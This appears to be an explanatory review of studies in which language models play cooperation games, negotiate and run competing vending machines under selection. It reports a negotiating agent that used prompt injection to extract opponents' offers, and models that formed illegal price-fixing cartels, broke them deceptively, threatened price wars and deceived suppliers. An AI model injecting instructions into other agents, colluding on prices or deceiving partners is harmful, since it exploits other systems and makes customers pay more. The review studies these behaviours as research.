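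With that goal and a risk of only 10 percent, Claude and Gemini again contributed about 20 units, although each player could have expected 36 if nobody had contributed. A player who strongly dislikes risk might still prefer a guaranteed 20. But when the researchers asked separately which plan earned more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk. Their contributions under the original prompt stayed much the same, so knowing which plan earned more was evidently not enough to change what they contributed.

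When grouped with five scripted partners that always contributed their share, Qwen contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its group almost always missed the target by exactly 2 units. At a risk of 90 percent, withholding those units reduced Qwen's expected payoff from 20 units to 2.2. Huynh and colleagues also calculated how selection would act on the measured payoffs. In a population of six playing together, selection favoured Qwen, even though groups failed more often as a result. In a population of 30 with randomly drawn groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

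### Three explanations

Models may cooperate because their training made them agreeable, because their training data describes cooperation as successful in repeated games, or because they calculate that it will raise their score. These three kinds of player can fare differently under selection. An agreeable player keeps cooperating when defectors arrive and may die out. A player applying a remembered rule such as Tit for Tat does as well as that rule does. A player that calculates should change its behaviour whenever the population or the match length makes another strategy better.

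Agreeable training best explains cooperation under prompts that leave the goal open. It fits the finding that models contributed even at zero risk, and that three of them contributed much less once the prompt stated a selfish goal. It explains less of the cooperation in *CoopEval*, where the models had such a goal and defected in single rounds but not in repeated ones. Older models may be an exception, since GPT-4o often cooperated in single rounds despite the same selfish goal, and GPT-4o mini kept cooperating in Payne and Alloui-Cros's very short matches until it died out.

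Knowledge of the literature could explain both parts of the *CoopEval* result, since textbooks teach defection in a single round and conditional cooperation in a repeated game. Even if the game's name were hidden, a model could still recognise it from the payoffs. The models also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues think this could be because the game is simple or because it appears often in training data. Qwen's refusal to pay in the last round seems to come from applying a familiar lesson about final rounds where it does not fit.

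The evidence for calculation is mixed. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini switched to defection when matches became very short, as a calculating player would. But calculation cannot explain why play changes with the size of the payoffs, unless the models make more mistakes with unusual numbers. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models' cooperation hardly changed with the continuation probability or the reward for cooperating.

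*CoopEval* found the same insensitivity in repeated games with continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This is weak evidence against calculation, because with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Tit for Tat resists invasion whenever the probability is at least one-half, so a calculating player could cooperate at all three values. In the reputation games, the models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, which is harder to reconcile with calculation.

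A better test would keep the continuation probability fixed and change the payoffs to move the threshold. Suppose the probability is 0.6 and the opponent plays Grim Trigger. With the usual payoffs, always cooperating earns 7.5 points on average and always defecting earns 6.5. If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but always defecting now earns 8. No strategy punishes defection more harshly than Grim Trigger, so always defecting also outscores always cooperating against any other opponent that would cooperate throughout with a cooperator. A model that calculates should switch to defection. A model that is merely agreeable should cooperate in both versions, and one that relies only on the rule that cooperation scores better when matches are likely to continue should also treat them alike.

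Two further comparisons would separate agreeableness from remembered advice. Researchers could tell a model that its opponent moves at random, regardless of what the model does. Cooperation would then have no strategic purpose and no support in the literature. They could also have a model play the same games before and after it is trained to be a helpful assistant. The earlier version has already been trained on text about Tit for Tat, so any cooperation that appears only in the later version would have to come from the assistant training.

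## Why the strategies that win may leave everyone worse off

A strategy spreads when it scores more than its rivals, while welfare is the average score of the whole population. A player can get ahead without raising that average, either by exploiting its rivals or by lowering their scores more than its own. A Moran process then copies the player more often, because only its share of the total score matters. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest matches, for example, the defecting types that took over ended up scoring little more than 1 point a round.

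### Gaining ground while earning less

After self-critique, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earn 2.57 points a round against cooperative ones, which earn 2.53. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earn 2.99 each, so aggression leaves the player 0.42 points worse off and its opponent 0.46. Willis and colleagues found that, with every prompt they gave ChatGPT-4o, an aggressive player lowers its own payoff and lowers its opponent's more.

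In a population of two, the aggressive player would have the higher fitness. In a larger population, a lone aggressive player gives up points in every match, while each cooperative player loses points in only one. If aggression costs the player g points a match and its opponent h, the aggressive player comes out ahead in a population of N only if

h > (N − 1)g.

With losses of 0.42 and 0.46, this is true only when N is 2. Harming others would work in larger populations if the player lost less by doing it. For example, a player that gave up 0.1 points against each opponent to make that opponent lose 1 point would come out ahead in any population of up to ten.

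The effect can also appear in larger populations when many players are already aggressive. The next table covers 12 players, each of whom meets all the others, and uses ChatGPT-4o's payoffs under the default prompt. Two cooperative players earn 3.00 each, and two aggressive players earn 1.81 each. When the two types meet, the aggressive player earns 2.09 and the cooperative one 1.55.

| Cooperative players out of 12 | Average for a cooperative player | Average for an aggressive player | Average for the population |
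|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.84 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 2.47 | 2.01 | 2.32 |

Suppose one of four cooperative players becomes aggressive. Its average score falls from 1.95 to 1.89 points, but the three remaining cooperative players fall further, to 1.81, so it now outscores them. The eight players that were already aggressive also lose slightly, so everyone earns less than before, even though selection now favours aggression.

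### The tipping point

In a large population with a fraction x of cooperative players, a cooperative player earns 3.00x + 1.55(1 − x) and an aggressive one earns 2.09x + 1.81(1 − x). The cooperative player earns more when 0.91x > 0.26(1 − x), or when x is above about 22 percent. In a population of 12, at least four players, or a third, must be cooperative for cooperative players to earn more. This share is higher because players do not play against themselves, so a cooperative player has one fewer cooperative opponent than an aggressive player.

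Average welfare in the large population is 1.81 + 0.02x + 1.17x², so it rises with the share of cooperative players, x. Above the tipping point, selection raises welfare towards 3.00 points a round. Below it, selection lowers welfare, but only from about 1.87 to 1.81. The larger loss is the shortfall from the 3.00 points that the same strategies would have earned if more of the population had started out cooperative.

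The simulations with 12 players fit this calculation. The mostly aggressive populations started with exactly the minimum of four cooperative or neutral players, and aggressive players took over in about two-thirds of runs, as expected by chance. The balanced populations started with eight, well above the tipping point, and aggressive players took over less than half as often as expected by chance.

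In so small a population, luck can carry a group past the tipping point, so the starting mix does not decide the outcome. By the formula for fixation probabilities, a group of just three cooperative or neutral players has a 28 percent chance of taking over. That is slightly more than the 25 percent it would have without selection, because selection strongly favors the group once it passes the tipping point. Even in the runs that began mostly aggressive, average welfare rose from about 1.94 points a round to about 2.2, because about a third of those runs reached nearly 3.00.

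Luck matters less in larger populations, which can help or hurt cooperation. Starting with 40 cooperative players out of 120, the same share as four out of 12, would put cooperation 12 players above its tipping point. Starting with 20 out of 120 would put it eight below, and cooperation would be much less likely to survive by luck than in a smaller population. The tipping point also depends on the model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the default prompt, two cooperative players out of 12 are enough, which helps explain why its aggressive strategies took over less often from the mostly aggressive start.

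### Hundreds of users in three group games

Willis and colleagues moved from pairs to groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies with either a Collective or a Selfish attitude. For each of three games, each model described 512 strategies per attitude and turned its descriptions into Python code, making 9,216 strategies in all. They split each set of 512 equally among prompts that used four different words for the attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective and "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for Selfish.

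All three games last 20 rounds, and in each round every player cooperates or defects. Players then learn how many of the others cooperated, but not which ones. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the whole group. In the collective risk game, players make the same choice, and everybody receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes. In the common resource game, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. The stock grows back fully if everybody cooperates, but one round in which everybody defects destroys it permanently.

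To study selection, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, the users played in random groups of either 4 or 64 until everybody had played four games. Willis and colleagues rescaled the total scores so that 0 was the lowest total a single player could get and 1 was the highest. Each user then compared scores with another user chosen at random and copied that user's model and attitude with a probability given by the Fermi rule, the formula from Han and colleagues' study of payoff size. In the main setting, the strength of selection, β, is 1, so a user copies somebody who scored 0.1 more with a probability of 52.5 percent and somebody who scored 0.1 less with a probability of 47.5 percent. Even when the other user has the largest possible lead, the probability of copying is only 73 percent. Users do not copy the particular strategy,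 because Willis and colleagues assume people often do not know what strategy their assistant is following.

The table gives the results when each user played 16 games per generation. Willis and colleagues report similar results with four games. Welfare is the amount by which the population's total payoff exceeded the lowest possible total, as a share of the gap between the lowest and highest possible totals.

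| Game | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 4: Collective share | Groups of 64: welfare | Groups of 64: Collective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 63% | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 19% | 23% | 9% |
| Common resource | 90% | 54% | 14% | 20% |

Welfare was much lower in the larger groups in every game. In the public goods game, the welfare percentage is also the cooperation rate, so only 4 percent of moves were cooperative. In the collective risk game, selection produced an outcome about as bad as universal defection, with a welfare of 23 percent. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24 percent rather than zero, because the lowest possible total comes from a group that falls one contributor short of the threshold, where the contributors contribute without any benefit. In the common resource game, 14 percent means that a group harvested about 2.3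 times its original stock over the 20 rounds, when it could have harvested 10.5 times that stock.

Stronger selection reduced the Collective share in nearly every case, but it did not always reduce welfare. In the common resource game with groups of 4, raising β from 0.25 to 4 cut the Collective share from 61 to 12 percent, while welfare rose from 83 to 94 percent. Gemini's Selfish strategies, which manage the resource well in small groups, made up 87 percent of the population at β = 4. An attitude is only an instruction, and its effect depends on how a model interprets it. For example, in the common resource game, all three models responded to the word "collective" with strategies closer to their Selfish ones than to the ones they wrote for its three synonyms.

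An earlier version of the paper tested six models, including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 70B, and prompted them for "Exploitative" rather than Selfish strategies. Its update rule kept the 64 highest-scoring users, had the rest copy others with probability proportional to those users' payoffs, and changed a user's model and attitude at random 10 percent of the time. With groups of 64, welfare was again low, at 5 to 20 percent, so the result for large groups does not depend on one set of models or one update rule.

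The ranking of the models differs between the two versions. In the earlier version, Claude Haiku 4.5's Exploitative strategies were the most common type at the end of at least 98 of the 100 runs in each game with groups of 64. In the current version, GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish strategies made up 66 percent of the population in the public goods game and 79 percent in the collective risk game, while Claude's made up 6 percent in both. The new competitors, the change from "Exploitative" to "Selfish" or the new update rule could explain the difference, so neither version shows that one company's model is generally the most successful free rider.

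Willis and colleagues say the simulations are meant to show where selection leads, not how quickly real users would get there. Users in the model always learn what others earned, have no brand loyalty, and can switch freely. The assistants cannot communicate, although groups of people often agree on limits by communicating.

### Why larger groups cooperate less

In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back k/n units, where k is the multiplier and n is the group size. With k at 2, the player gets back 0.50 units in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64. The contribution yields 2 units for the group as a whole in both cases, but the player loses 0.50 units in the small group and 0.97 in the large one.

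The other two games have the same problem. In the collective risk game, a contribution changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contribution short. In the common resource game, overharvesting leaves the defector with a smaller stock to draw on in the next round, but one player in a large group reduces the stock very little.

| Effect of one player's choice | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
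|---|---|---|
| Public goods: return on contributing 1 unit | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Collective risk: average return on contributing 1 unit, if each other player has a 40% chance of contributing | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Common resource: fall in the next round's stock if one player defects and everybody else cooperates | 16% | 0.8% |

These figures cover only the immediate effect of one choice. In repeated play, the choice can have further effects if other players respond to it, but they have less reason to respond in a large group. GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical Collective strategy for the public goods game cooperates as long as at least half of the group cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects until cooperation recovers. One defector among 64 players barely changes that share.

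The same rule makes cooperation collapse sooner in large groups once Selfish players are common. Suppose that 40 percent of the population cooperates in the first round and the rest defect. A random group of 4 then has at least two cooperators 52 percent of the time, so its conditional cooperators often keep cooperating. A random group of 64 has at least 32 cooperators only about 7 percent of the time, because the share of cooperators in a large group is nearly always close to the share in the population.

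Collective strategies more likely succeed in small groups because each player has more influence there than because of lucky groupings, in which cooperators meet only each other and do very well. The earlier version of the paper attributed their success partly to such luck. If luck were essential, playing 16 games per generation instead of four should have weakened cooperation, because users' luck averages out over more games, but cooperation changed little.

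Anonymity also prevents players from singling out defectors. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two players, retaliation affects only the player who defected, but in these group games a player can retaliate only by withholding cooperation from everybody. Tit for Tat therefore has no good equivalent, because retaliating also hurts the other cooperators and may cause them to stop cooperating.

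### When cooperation costs more than it is worth

So far welfare has been low because selection removed cooperation. Welfare can also fall while cooperation rises, if the rewards or punishments that sustain cooperation use up more than it yields. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) simulated 50 players in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Players scored 1 point for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Some cooperators also gave up 1 point to punish each defector they met. In a second model, they gave up 1 point to reward each cooperator instead.

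Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, but reward produced higher welfare in most cases. A punishment lowers both players' payoffs, whereas a reward can raise the recipient's payoff by more than it lowers the giver's. Making punishments harsher without changing how much the punisher lost usually lowered welfare further.

For example, suppose punishment takes 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the defector. Without punishment, the punisher would get −1 points and the defector 2, a total of 1. Punishment leaves them with −2 and −1, which lowers the total to −3. The next table gives the average payoff in a large population where players meet at random.

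| Population | Cooperation | Average payoff per match |
|---|---|---|
| Half cooperate, nobody punishes | 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% cooperate and punish | 80% | 0.16 |
| 89% cooperate and punish | 89% | 0.50 |
| 98% cooperate and punish | 98% | 0.90 |

The population with 80 percent cooperation is worse off than the one with 50 percent cooperation and no punishment. Cooperation has to reach 89 percent before welfare recovers to 0.50. Above that level, punishment does little harm because few defectors are left to punish.

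In this example, punishers earn more than defectors once they make up over half of the population, so selection could carry the population to the point where punishment is rarely needed. But whenever defectors are present, cooperators who never punish earn even more, because they don't give up any of their payoff to punish. If they replace the punishers, defectors can return, and the population has to bear the losses from punishment again. Language models can cause similar losses, as Gemini's agents did by punishing often in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game.

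An outside institution can supply the incentives instead, but its spending counts against welfare. Han and colleagues found that equally efficient rewards and punishments produced the same level of cooperation, but rewards gave positive welfare over a much wider range of costs and sizes. The incentive that gave the highest welfare was sometimes too small to produce full cooperation. When cooperators received only 0.7 points for each point the institution spent, welfare was highest at about 50 percent cooperation. When each point spent on punishment took 3 points from a defector, welfare was highest at about 80 percent cooperation.

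Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, studied rewards in a donation game where cooperating costs a player 0.6 and gives the other player 1.2. Let a be the number of points a cooperator receives for each point the institution spends. In a large population, an institution has to spend about 0.6/a per cooperator to make cooperating as profitable as defecting. Each cooperator then adds

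1.2 − 0.6/a

to welfare. This is 0.60 if the reward is a pure transfer (a = 1), 0.45 if a is 0.8, and nothing if a is 0.5. With a less efficient reward than that, the population would be better off if everybody defected and the institution spent nothing.

Spending too much on a worthwhile reward can undo its benefit. The formula Nguyen and colleagues use for the long-run frequency of cooperation gives about 99 percent when the reward costs 0.83 per cooperator, assuming 100 players, a = 0.8, a selection strength of 1 and rare mutations. Average welfare is then 0.43. A reward costing 2 raises cooperation by less than one percentage point and cuts welfare to 0.20.

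Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* that the best incentive is either zero or close to a simple target. They also found that welfare can have several local peaks as the incentive grows, so an institution that raises spending gradually and stops when welfare falls may miss the best level. For a pure transfer, they found a single best reward, beyond which welfare declines.

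That last result depends on how they measure welfare. Both papers by Nguyen and colleagues add up the payoffs in mixed populations only until one strategy has taken over. A slow takeover can therefore score higher than a quick one, even if both end in full cooperation. A larger pure transfer speeds up the takeover and so lowers the total. If the time spent in full cooperation also counted, a larger transfer would not reduce welfare, since it costs the population nothing overall and makes cooperation more common. For rewards that waste part of the money, the advice to spend just enough still holds under this long-run measure, as the example with 100 players shows.

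The 2025 paper also simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing its four neighbours. The reward that achieved high cooperation at the lowest cost often did not give the highest welfare. Costs could also affect welfare in *CoopEval*, where the mediators and contracts were free for the players. If players had been charged a fee for them, repetition, which did almost as well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, might have given higher welfare.

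### When selection also raises welfare

In repeated two-player games, selection often favors strategies that also improve welfare. With self-critique or the Prose prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earn less than its cooperative ones against opponents of every attitude. Willis and colleagues point out that users would then have no incentive to choose aggression, and a large population would have no tipping point. In the repeated games of *CoopEval*, selection raised both cooperation and the average payoff.

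The results for large groups are consistent with these findings, because retaliation works much less well in large groups. The results for pairs do not suggest that hundreds of users would manage a shared resource well. The pair results are the better guide to real systems whose agents deal with identifiable partners, and the large-group results are the better guide to systems whose agents affect one another only through something they share.

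Selection raises welfare in repeated pairs only if matches last long enough for a defector to lose more from retaliation than it gained by defecting. Cooperative players' initial share of the population must also be above the tipping point, unless cooperation is the better reply even to an aggressive player. Mistakes make both conditions harder to meet because cooperators then earn less from each other. Even when both conditions are met, selection can fail to raise welfare in a population of only a few players, because a player can win there by harming its rivals or by luck.

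If cooperation depends on rewards, punishments or an enforcer, these have to reduce the total payoff by less than the cooperation raises it. The scores also have to include everyone the game affects, such as the customers of sellers who cooperate to keep prices high.

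## Competitions in negotiation and pricing

Players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can communicate only through their moves. Agents that negotiate or sell goods can also make promises and threats, refuse a deal and choose from a wide range of prices. This gives them more ways to cooperate but often changes their incentives too, so a result from one kind of competition may not carry over to the other.

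### A negotiation tournament modelled on Axelrod's

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents and then had every agent negotiate with every other. The first version of the study covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the later one, published in PNAS in 2026, covers over 180,000. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Participants practised on the sale of a used lamp and got feedback from a test round before submitting their final prompts.

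The final round had three scenarios. In one, a buyer and a seller bargained only over the price of a chair, so if they reached a deal, one side's gain was the other's loss. In the other two, a landlord and a tenant or a recruiter and a job candidate had several issues to settle, and both sides could gain by giving way on the issues they cared less about. The standard instructions told every agent that it could walk away without a deal.

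Vaccaro and colleagues scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value the two sides created, the impression they left on the other agent and the number of turns they needed. An agent could therefore gain simply by being pleasant to deal with, whereas Axelrod counted only a player's own points.

The payoffs are not those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a deal is worth 10 points in total, a firm negotiator gets 8 of them from a flexible one, and two firm negotiators never agree.

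| | Other is flexible | Other is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Firm** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. The best reply to a firm negotiator is to give way, because 2 points are better than none, whereas the best reply to a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. Selection therefore works differently here. If a fraction x of a large population is flexible, flexible negotiators earn an average of 5x + 2(1 − x) points and firm ones earn 8x. Flexible negotiators earn more when x is below 0.4, and firm ones when it is above. Selection would therefore keep both types, with an average of 3.2 points each, although everybody would earn 5 if all were flexible.

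The scenarios with several issues are somewhat closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents have to reveal their priorities to find a good trade, and an agent that learns the other's priorities while hiding its own can take a larger share. But each negotiation was separate, so an agent could not reward or punish a partner in a later meeting, as Tit for Tat does.

### How warm and ruthless agents fared

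Vaccaro and colleagues measured warmth by having GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised friendliness, empathy and understanding of the other side. Warm agents reached deals more often in every kind of scenario. They also earned more points and created more value in scenarios with several issues. Warmth helped mainly by preventing negotiations from collapsing. Counting only negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more.

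An agent's average score is the share of negotiations it closes multiplied by its average points per deal. If a warm agent closes 90 percent of its negotiations at 50 points each, it averages 45. A ruthless agent that gets 65 points per deal does better only if it closes more than 69 percent.

Comparing only completed deals probably exaggerates the disadvantage of being warm. A ruthless agent's completed deals are mostly with partners that gave in, while a warm agent's also include partners that would have walked out on a tougher opponent. The main result has a similar problem, because participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. Adding the same friendly paragraph to a random half of the prompts would show how much warmth itself contributes.

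A press release for the study, distributed by GlobeNewswire (2026), describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics and dismiss fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport and then use what it had learned to get as much as possible, did well. Its success is a reason not to equate warmth with cooperation, because an agent can be friendly for purely selfish reasons. Vaccaro compares the warm agents to Axelrod's nice programs, but those programs earned their points by cooperating over many rounds, and most of them retaliated when an opponent defected.

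An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents text that they treated as an instruction to list the offers they were prepared to make, exploiting a weakness that people do not share. It was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked near the bottom for the impression it left, which lowered its overall rank. This trick might have spread if selection had copied agents according to points alone. Deception was not necessary for a high score, though. The agent that earned the most points in the scenarios with several issues prepared at length before each negotiation, hid its reasoning and left the second-best impression of all.

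### Walking away as punishment

An agent that walks away from a deal denies its partner any gain from it. This works without a court or regulator, even if the two never meet again. Tit for Tat can punish a defection only in the next round, but a negotiator can refuse an unfair offer before it takes effect.

Refusing a deal can lose an agent points, however, if it has no better alternative. By rejecting a final offer of 2 points out of 10, it gives up 2 points to deprive the other side of 8. An agent that accepts every profitable final offer would score more. Selection on points would favour such agents, and once they were common, ruthless negotiators would meet little resistance. Cooperators who give up points to punish defectors face the same problem. Vaccaro and colleagues did not let successful agents multiply, so their competition did not test whether agents would keep walking away under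 selection.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, compared people, language models and specially built Bayesian agents in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

GPT-4o mini is also an old model. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark based on business-school negotiation cases, reports that leading models now negotiate at the level of MBA students. Stronger models might resist tricks like the one "Inject+Voss" used, or find better ones.

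### Selection without knowing the rules

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, did include selection and added a control that most evolutionary experiments with language models lack. In each run, 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a question. Nobody told them how the market paid, that they could go bankrupt, or whether their answers were right.

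Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other charged 1 unit for each token, a short piece of text, that the agent produced. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and had the model write a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the condition without selection, they removed two agents at random in every round and had the model write variations on the prompts of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

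| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

With the fine, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even, and one with the initial accuracy of 37 percent lost an average of 215 units a round. The token charge favoured prompts that told the model to answer without showing its working, such as "You are a silent calculator". Agents with these prompts made more mistakes because the model needs to write out its steps to solve such problems reliably. The market with the token charge did not penalise mistakes, so accuracy collapsed along with token use.

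Without selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but it was about half the 57-point rise in the market with fines. Drift from rewriting prompts could therefore explain part of that market's improvement, though probably less than half, because the market replaced only 0.74 agents a round on average, which gave the model fewer opportunities to rewrite prompts. Selection still made a difference, since final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than without selection, but the increase in tokens was not significantly larger.

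The evidence for selection is clearer in the market with the token charge. This market replaced almost exactly as many agents per round as the condition without selection, and its accuracy and token use both moved opposite to the apparent drift. In eight of its ten runs, all the agents in the last round descended from a single founder.

This market does not resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma, because no agent's answer affects what another agent earns in that round. The agents could not cooperate, betray one another or communicate. But the experiment is relevant to cooperation because selection changed a trait that the market did not reward. Selection for profit could likewise make agents more or less cooperative without anybody intending it, if the prompts that earn the most also affect how agents treat one another. A simple test would be to have the evolved agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.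 Selection could also harm outsiders, as in the market with the token charge, where the agents' customers paid for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten.

### Price agreements between vending machines

In the Vending-Bench Arena, a contest run by the testing company Andon Labs, language models manage competing vending machines for a simulated year. A contest in July 2026 pitted Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that the models knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. They could write to one another and complain to the management, but it never acted on complaints, so any agreement depended on the models themselves.

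Sol arranged the first agreement, which set a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. Once the others had accepted, it lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus also charged $2.14. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

This kind of pricing can have the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest and split their purchases equally when prices are the same.

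| Prices | Daily profit |
|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $65 each |
| One charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $192 for the cheaper seller, nothing for the others |
| All three charge $2.14 | $64 each |
| All three charge $1.60 | $10 each |

The first seller to undercut gains $127 on the first day. If the others only match its price, it loses $1 a day after that, so breaking the agreement pays unless the agreement would otherwise have lasted at least another 127 days. If they respond by charging $1.60, it loses $55 a day, which wipes out its gain within three days. A price war deters undercutting much more than matching does, but the sellers who start it lose just as much as the undercutter. The real contest was more complicated, since the models also chose products, negotiated with suppliers and traded with one another.

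Opus proposed or joined price agreements in all six runs. It also tried to divide the products among the sellers, offered its rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later returned to similar schemes. The balances in the next table are approximate and come from TechFeed's summary of an article by the news site RuntimeWire.

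| Model | Agreements broken in all runs | Final balance in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | about $3,200 |

Opus broke the most agreements, but it was not necessarily the least reliable partner per agreement, because a model that makes more agreements has more of them to break. The balances also do not show that breaking agreements was profitable. Opus came second, and Kimi, which broke the fewest, came last.

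In a separate test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a single machine without competitors. Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619.37, the reverse of their order in the contest. These results are not evidence about cooperation, because the models had no rivals to make agreements with.

Models have differed in their tendency to fix prices, even when they come from the same company. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of those three models colluded when tested in September 2026, although all three deceived suppliers. Over four contests, GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. Together they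 made about $9,000 more than the three earlier models had in July. Because the models were different, this does not show that collusion lowers profits, but the sellers evidently did not need to collude to do well.

Inc. Russia also reports that the researchers cautioned that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the test is better for producing individual observations than for ranking models by reliability. These contests had no selection, which could spread either undercutting or collusion. Within one market, a seller that undercuts an agreement earns more than those that keep it, so copying the most profitable seller would spread undercutting. But sellers that keep an agreement earn more than sellers in a price war, so copying the most profitable sellers across many separate markets could spread collusion. A language model that advises sellers could also spread collusion. Pilgrim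 and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yingtao Tian in which such a model wrote guidance that two agents used to coordinate their prices.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Sellers who keep a price agreement are cooperating in the same sense as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their extra profit comes from customers, who are not players. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier contest in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised an agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

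To see who gains and who loses, suppose 400 people would each buy one bottle at a low enough price, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $4. A customer gains the difference between that maximum and the price. The sellers again pay $1.50 a bottle.

| Price | Bottles sold | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | 240 | $24 | $288 | $312 |
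| $2.15 | 185 | $120 | $171 | $291 |
| $3.00 | 100 | $150 | $50 | $200 |

Of these prices, $3 gives the sellers the highest profit but produces the lowest total benefit for everyone combined. Part of the customers' loss goes to the sellers, and the rest benefits nobody, because some people who would pay more than a bottle costs to supply no longer buy one. A welfare measure that includes only the players' payoffs, like the one used in the tournaments, would rank $3 as the best price even though it does the most harm overall.

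Breaking an agreement can therefore help outsiders. Sol's betrayal saved its customers only a cent a bottle, but a lasting price war would have saved them much more. In another contest, GPT-5.5 won simply by offering lower prices, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. A cooperation rate would make such a seller look worse than one that kept a price-fixing agreement all year.

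A seller that is dishonest with its rivals may still treat its customers badly. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5, which broke the most price agreements, paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across six contests. To judge cooperation in a market, researchers would have to record prices, refunds and what suppliers receive, as well as how often sellers keep their promises to one another.
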